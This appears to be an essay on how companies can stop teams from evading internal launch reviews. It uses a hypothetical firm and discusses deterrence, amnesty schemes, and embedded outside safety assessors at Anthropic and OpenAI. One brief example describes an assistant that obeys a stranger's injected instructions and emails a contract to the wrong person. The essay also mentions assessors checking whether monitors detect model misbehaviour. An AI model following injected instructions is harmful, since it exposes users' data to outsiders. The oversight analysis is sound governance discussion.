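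DORA's description of its earlier research is confusing. The 2019 report describes heavy approval processes as "negatively correlated with change failure rates", which literally means that heavier approval went with fewer failures. But the 2018 book *Accelerate*, which used the 2014–2017 surveys, reported no correlation, according to the passage quoted in Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*. Neither version shows that outside approval by itself makes ordinary failures more common.

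Respondents who knew the steps from submission to acceptance, and were confident of getting through them in time, were also 1.8 times as likely to be in the top group. This supports publishing rulings and setting predictable deadlines, whoever does the reviewing.

DORA recommends approval by a colleague during development, backed by automated tests. Its current guidance, *Streamlining change approval*, warns against treating all changes equally and advises teams to flag high-risk ones early for extra scrutiny. It also leaves boards a role in decisions that trade speed against business risk. The email feature involves such a decision, so DORA's advice doesn't rule out a review gate for it.

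Other evidence on approval boards is thinner. High Scalability's *The Swedbank Outage shows that Change Controls don't work* (2023) cites a study in which Britain's financial regulator examined about a million software changes. Boards approved more than 90% of the major ones, and some firms' boards rejected nothing in 2019. The approval rate alone can't tell us whether boards approve changes without properly examining them or teams prepare better because they know that someone will look.

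Later DORA reports concentrate on AI. In the programme's 2025 survey of about 5,000 people, reported by TechTarget, AI use was associated with delivering more software, but often with less stability (Harvey, 2025, *DORA 2025*). Google Cloud (2025) attributes the instability to a growing volume of changes where testing and other controls are weak. This makes checking more important than it was in 2019, though it isn't evidence for outside boards. GitHub's AI assistant, Copilot, can now approve code changes as well as comment on them (Smith, 2026, *GitHub Puts Copilot in the Approval Seat for Pull Requests*). A company that adopts DORA's advice on approval by a colleague now has to decide whether that colleague must be a person.

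There are several reasons not to apply DORA's result on failures to rare, severe harms. The same people report both their company's approval process and its results. Companies also often add approvals after something goes wrong, which would make approvals look useless even if they helped. And a launch can do harm without counting as a failure. If Wexcombe's assistant follows a stranger's instructions and emails a contract to the wrong person, the release may look like a success because the service hasn't gone down.

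Rare harms are also hard to count. Suppose one Wexcombe launch in 2,000 causes severe harm, and outside review would halve that rate. At 400 launches a year, the company would expect one severe harm every five years without the review and one every ten years with it. The chance of seeing none in five years would be 37% without the review and 61% with it, so five years without a severe harm would be very weak evidence that the review worked. A survey can measure ordinary failures much better because they are far more common, but colleagues who are good at spotting a broken button may still miss a danger outside their own field.

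### Meta's automated risk review

One objection to faster, simpler review is that it may end evasion only by approving nearly everything. Meta's changes to its risk review are a large real-world case. Allyn and Bond (2025) reported in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* that internal documents obtained by NPR described a plan to automate up to 90% of the company's risk assessments. Previously, risk assessors had to approve new features before those features could reach billions of users. Under the new process, a product team completes a questionnaire and in most cases gets an "instant decision" that lists risks and requirements. The team then confirms that it has met the requirements.

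Critics objected to both the automation and the self-assessment. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts and that the company doesn't judge them mainly on privacy. He said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". He thought Meta could streamline its reviews, but that their quality would suffer if it automated them too much.

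Calli Schroeder and Mayu Tobin-Miyaji of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, argued in *Does Meta Care About User Safety?* (2025) that an AI trained on Meta's past decisions would copy the company's past tolerance for risk. They also argued that AI can't identify new risks at all, which is too strong a claim about current models. Their point about tolerance is harder to answer, because even a very capable system can consistently apply a bad standard.

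Meta says the critics have misunderstood the change. It told NPR it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and auditing the results, but the documents showed it was considering automation in sensitive areas such as AI safety and risks to young people. Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer, said that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta" (IAPP's *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*). In his account, people write rules in advance, such as when a product must delete data, and software applies them. Anything the software flags or the rules don't cover goes to a person.

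In NPR's account, however, the documents gave product teams much of the choice about whether to ask for human review. Both accounts could be true if the software sends some cases to human reviewers and teams can volunteer others. How easily teams could evade review would then depend on how much the software relies on their own answers. If Wexcombe's team can tick "display fix" and get instant approval, redescription has become easier than it was with a scope officer.

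Michel Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for product, has since described an AI system that could reduce this problem (*How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, 2026). He says it fills in forms, scans product proposals and looks for problems while engineers are still writing code. In most cases, experts check its first pass for accuracy. Meta conducts tens of thousands of reviews a year, so the system could save a lot of routine work. Software that reads the code is also harder to mislead than software that reads only a questionnaire.

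It is less clear whether Meta spends the saved time on difficult cases. The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025), citing a New York Times article, reports that Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its risk organisation in October 2025. Protti told staff that automation had produced "more accurate and reliable compliance outcomes". A drop in routine reviews would justify having fewer reviewers, but the cut also leaves fewer people to notice what the software misses.

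The objection therefore remains unresolved in Meta's case. A 2020 US Federal Trade Commission order requires the company to assess the risks of each new or modified product, according to EPIC's *Letter calling for FTC oversight and suspension of Meta's AI chatbot advertising*. A questionnaire for every launch could bring the coverage rate close to 100%, but that wouldn't show how many problems the review finds. Protti calls the results clear but gives no figures for problems found or missed.

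Wexcombe's stricter review, described earlier, found 20.8 of the 40 serious problems. A questionnaire that covered all 40 launches but found only half of the problems would find 20. Slightly more problems would reach users, even though evasion would have disappeared from the records.

A company can measure how often its review software approves launches with serious problems by having experts recheck a random sample of automatic approvals without seeing the software's reasoning. The sample has to be large. If the software approves 20,000 launches a year and experts recheck 200 of them and find no serious problems, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%, or 300 launches. The company should also run the software on old launches that it knows caused harm, using the forms the teams filed at the time, and count how many the software would have sent to a person.

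## Penalties, amnesties and outside checks

Even with a good review process, Wexcombe will sometimes find a launch that skipped review. Suppose an invoice shows that the email team has been sending customers' messages to a new supplier for three weeks without the privacy lawyers knowing. Nobody knows yet whether the team hid this or didn't realise it needed approval. The risk to customers is the same either way, so the company should deal with the launch before it judges the team.

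### After a suspected evasion

| Step | Who decides | What happens at Wexcombe |
|---|---|---|
| Contain the launch | The scope officer on duty | The team stops sending messages to the supplier that day and keeps all its records |
| Establish intent | An investigator from internal audit | The investigator reads the planning documents and hears the team's account |
| Review the work late | The usual reviewers | The privacy lawyers find out what the supplier received and whether customers need to know |
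| Correct the rule, if it was unclear | The owner of the review policy | If the form never asked about suppliers, it gets a question about them |
| Sanction deliberate concealment | A panel of a personnel manager, an employment lawyer and a director from another product | The panel reads the investigator's report and hears the team before deciding |

The late review should start at once, alongside the investigation, because customers may already need help. Suspicion is enough to justify containment, because containment isn't a punishment. If customers depend on the feature, the scope officer can limit it instead of switching it off.

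Reviewers give evidence in this process but don't judge the team. A reviewer who wrote a confusing form has a reason to blame the team that misread it. Teams would also say less in ordinary reviews if reviewers could later punish them for their answers.

Intent is hard to establish from one clue. Suppose a fifth of missed reviews are deliberate, and a team that missed its review used a different name for its launch on the form than in its own meetings. If 60% of deliberate evaders and 10% of honest teams do this, then out of 100 missed reviews, 12 deliberate and eight honest ones will show the mismatch. The chance that this team acted deliberately is 60%, which justifies more investigation but is far too low to punish anyone. A manager's message saying "keep the lawyers out of this until we've launched" is much stronger evidence, and the panel should then sanction the manager rather than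 the engineers who followed the instruction.

### Likely penalties and severe penalties

In the earlier comparison, doubling the penalty deters a team exactly as much as doubling its chance of being caught. Research on crime suggests that the chance of being caught matters more. The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed this research in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) and found much better evidence that a high chance of capture deters crime than that longer sentences do.

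One study he discusses comes from Buenos Aires. After a terrorist attack on a Jewish centre in July 1994, the government posted police around the clock outside Jewish and Muslim institutions. Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky found about 75% fewer car thefts on the guarded blocks than on unguarded ones, with little effect a block or two away. The government hadn't chosen the blocks because of car theft, so the police probably caused the difference.

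Severity had a smaller effect in California, where people with two serious convictions faced 25 years to life for another felony under a "three strikes" law. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok compared them with people who had also been tried twice for serious offences but whose second trial ended in a lesser conviction. Those facing the longer sentence had roughly 20% fewer arrests, a modest reduction for a threat of decades in prison.

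Mild penalties can work if they are quick and certain, but they haven't worked everywhere. In a Hawaiian trial, judges sent people on probation to jail for a few days every time they broke a rule. After a year, 21% had been arrested again, against 47% of a comparison group. A later trial of the same approach, with about 1,500 people in four other states, found no clear difference in arrests.

A product manager has more to lose from a bad reputation than most people in these studies, so the effects will differ in size, though probably not in direction. Wexcombe would likely gain more by paying an auditor to match launches against invoices than by raising its suspension from 60 days to 120. A very harsh penalty can even make punishment less likely, because managers hesitate to impose one they think is excessive.

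### When a fine becomes a price

Small penalties can increase the behaviour they are meant to deter. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini tracked late pickups at ten childcare centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. After the first four weeks, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, a little under $3, per child when parents were more than ten minutes late. Lateness at those centres rose over the following weeks to about twice its earlier level and stayed there after they dropped the fine in week 17. The four centres without a fine saw no such rise.

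Parents may have felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting until the fine let them see the wait as a cheap service. They may also have learned from the small fine that the centres would do nothing worse. Both explanations fit the results, and a fine of $300 would presumably have worked. Ten centres is a small sample, but the contrast with the unfined centres makes coincidence unlikely.

Ann Tenbrunsel and David Messick tested the first explanation more directly in *Sanctioning Systems, Decision Frames, and Cooperation* (1999). Participants played managers in an industry whose companies had agreed to run costly equipment that reduced pollution. Those who faced a small chance of inspection and a small fine for breaking the agreement kept to it less than those who faced no penalty. They were also more likely to see the choice as a business decision rather than an ethical one. The factories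 and pollution were imaginary, so real managers might have behaved better or worse.

If Wexcombe charged a team's budget $2,000 for every launch that skipped review, a director with a customer waiting might happily pay and consider the matter settled. The 60-day suspension is harder to treat as a fee because the team loses what it gained by skipping review, but a team can still calculate whether skipping is worth it. The company should therefore also explain whom the review protects, and the panel should say plainly when someone has done wrong.

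### What aviation protects

A company that punishes honest mistakes will hear about fewer of them. American aviation dealt with this problem after December 1974, when a TWA airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of landing clearance and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew reported this to United, but the warning didn't reach TWA's pilots.

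The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power over licences, took over collecting the reports in 1976. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System removes names and other identifying details before analysts share a report.

The protection has two parts. The FAA may not use a report to NASA as evidence in an enforcement case. If it learns of the violation some other way, it can still record a finding against the pilot, but it waives the fine or suspension when four conditions hold:

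- the violation was inadvertent
- it involved no crime, no accident and no sign that the pilot is unqualified
- the FAA has found no other violation by that person in the past five years
- the person sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of the date they learned of it or should have.

Reports about crimes and accidents get no protection at all, and NASA passes them to the authorities with the names attached.

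NASA has received more than two million reports. They can reveal a confusing runway sign or a badly worded instruction, and how pilots came to misread it, but not how common such problems are, because reporting is voluntary and nobody verifies most of the accounts. If 40 pilots report separate events of the same kind, at least 40 probably happened, but the true number might be 50 or 5,000. A rise in reports could be due to more danger or to more trust in the system.

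Wexcombe could offer a similar amnesty to anyone who reports a missed review within ten working days. If twelve reports mention the same unclear question, Wexcombe has good reason to rewrite it. If a product team files no reports, Wexcombe can conclude very little from that. Removing names protects people less in a company with 100 launches a quarter, because a report about automatic email replies can only have come from one team. An outside firm should receive the reports and promise to keep the reporter's name from managers, except where users are in danger.

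### Does amnesty invite abuse?

A team might skip review on purpose and then report itself to escape the penalty. If the feature could stay on during the late review, the team would gain 15 working days. If Wexcombe always switched it off, the team would gain no extra live days. For example, a team that launches on day 0, reports itself on day 10 and waits 15 days for review would relaunch on day 25, after ten live days. A team that filed properly on day 0 and launched on day 15 would also have had ten live days by day 25.

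Containment therefore removes the gain in time, but a team that had promised customers a launch on day 0 would still have kept its promise. This is a good reason to exclude deliberate violations from the protection, as aviation does. The five-year condition is also useful, because a team that reports an "accidental" omission every quarter should lose the protection.

Evidence from environmental law is mildly reassuring. The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that companies that reported themselves went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance. These companies may have been better run to begin with, so the study can't show that the policy caused the improvement, but it is some evidence that most of them were not abusing the policy.

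Excluding deliberate evasion from an amnesty gives the people who know most about it a reason to keep quiet. Competition authorities address this problem in cartels through leniency programs, under which the first company to confess can escape prosecution, so each member has to worry that another will confess first. Wexcombe could do something similar by reducing the penalty for the first team member to report a deliberate evasion before anyone starts looking for it, and by fully protecting junior staff who report that a superior ordered it. A manager planning to hide a launch would then have to trust everyone on the team not to report it.

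### When an executive evades review

None of this works well against a chief executive. Suppose Wexcombe's chief executive falsely tells staff that the lawyers have exempted the email feature. The scope officer can't suspend the chief executive, and everyone on the disciplinary panel ultimately works for that person.

Only the board can discipline a chief executive, so reviewers need a way to reach it without going through management. At Wexcombe, the head of review could meet the independent directors every quarter, with no executives in the room, and report the coverage rate, every override and any disputed exemption. The chief executive should need the board's consent to dismiss the head of review. US law on company accounting is a partial precedent. Since 2002, it has required the audit committees of listed companies to have a procedure for employees to make confidential, anonymous complaints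 about accounting.

Even a well-informed board may be unable to act. OpenAI's directors fired Sam Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all of the company's employees threatened to leave, Altman returned within days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. Directors who expect the same result may hesitate to use their power, so it helps if outsiders can also learn what happened.

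Employees who report executives need protection. California's SB 53 forbids AI developers to retaliate against certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the authorities, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give the reporter monthly updates and share the reports every quarter with directors and officers, except any the report accuses. The ban on retaliation covers only employees responsible for assessing or managing the most serious safety incidents. An engineer on an ordinary product would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking and so may not cover a report that a team skipped the company's own review.

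### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside assessors don't depend on an executive for promotion. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed a team of them in the company. The team would verify "adherence to safety practices and commitments" and report incidents, which is close to what an auditor looking for evasion would do (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*).

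Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from the nonprofit METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic says it is doing this because it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything, since some information would help malicious actors or competitors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and a workspace. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can require redactions but can't veto the publication of METR's conclusions.

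Altman had also endorsed employee-like access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Depending on the assessment, OpenAI offers them "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and monitoring systems (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

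The other two assessors have published their conditions in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Six people with employee-like access | Six people for four months, within agreed limits | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected evaluations; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
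| Publication | Its own conclusions, with no veto | Two reports, which can use what staff say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently | One report, covering only models that OpenAI has released |
| Redaction | Anthropic can remove non-public information | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can ask to remove intellectual property and other non-public information |
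| What the assessor can say about redactions | Whether Anthropic made any, and whether findings depended on them | How they affect its conclusions | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

Transluce says that its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. It takes no payment from OpenAI, and it will give its full, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also take disputes directly to that committee without going through executives.

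OpenAI's terms are still looser than they were a year earlier. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) required assessors to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything, and even their contract terms were confidential. The Transluce pilot has changed less than the others in one respect because, like the older contracts, it treats results from unreleased models as confidential by default.

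Even when outside reviewers have good access, redaction can remove much of the evidence from their published report. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing, so readers know how much they are taking on trust, but they can't check the redacted evidence themselves. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. That reason is plausible for a report on the pace of a company's research, but it would be much weaker as a reason for hiding a skipped review.

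Gyges thinks METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic, because it has too few staff, has close social ties to AI companies and can lose its access whenever Anthropic chooses. METR itself discloses the social ties. The more serious problem is that Anthropic can end METR's access, whereas a bank can't dismiss its government examiners. But an assessor that can announce that it lost access still makes it riskier for a company to hide something.

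In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics of the programme said that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and only two seem able to talk to employees. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

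The approval rule matters a great deal when executives evade review, because an engineer can't confidentially report an executive through an assessor who has to tell the company first. The published scopes cover how models behave and whether OpenAI's tests and monitors would detect that behavior, but none includes counting the launches that skipped review. An assessor could count them using release logs, review records and the list of overrides. The resulting coverage rate would reveal no trade secrets, so a company would have little excuse to redact it.

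Publication can also come late. In principles it set out in September, OpenAI asks for time to fix findings before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This delay makes sense for a security hole that an attacker could use, but it is usually unnecessary for a missed review once the company has contained the launch.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

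At the start of October 2026, between Altman's promise and the November agreements, OpenAI fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. The Associated Press quoted the company as saying the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

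The researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, dispute this in a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Korbak was the technical contact for METR in the investigation of the Hugging Face breach. The letter says that OpenAI was developing its policies for that investigation as it went along, and that he tried to follow them as they stood. Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI reasoning readable to monitors. The letter says he checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked the IT staff to remove that access. She accidentally opened a sensitive message, and says she told the executive within minutes.

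All three deny leaking to the press. Balesni says he was told he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, according to Koch (2026). That source, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, is an opinion piece by people who support whistleblowers.

OpenAI hasn't published its evidence, and might be unable to without exposing the information it says the researchers mishandled, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. If the researchers knowingly broke clear rules, OpenAI was entitled to act. Assessors also need staff who protect secrets, since no company will open its systems to people who leak. If the letter is accurate, people lost their jobs for contact with outsiders that their work required. Wang's case would be especially discouraging, because she reported her own mistake at once, which is what an amnesty is meant to encourage.

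The dismissals may make staff less willing to report problems even if OpenAI's account is correct. An employee who can't see the evidence knows only that colleagues who talked to evaluators no longer work there. The letter's request that OpenAI write down how employees may work with outside safety organisations is sensible whoever is right.

Good written policies help only if employees trust them. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (January 2026) called OpenAI's whistleblowing policy the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies. But the two employees who warned OpenAI's executives about weak monitoring had already used an internal route. They complained that nothing changed, which a better form or hotline wouldn't fix. A reporting process also needs someone who must answer by a set date, and a way for employees to reach the board when the answer comes from the person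 whose decision they are questioning.

To check whether staff have become afraid to report, a company can count how many of the unreviewed launches its auditor finds had already been reported by an employee. This is a better measure than the total number of reports, which also falls when there are fewer problems. Suppose Wexcombe's employees had reported nine of 18 such launches before a disputed dismissal and three of 18 after it. The sample would be too small to prove that staff had become less willing to report, but the board should have someone who doesn't work for the chief executive ask them why the share fell.
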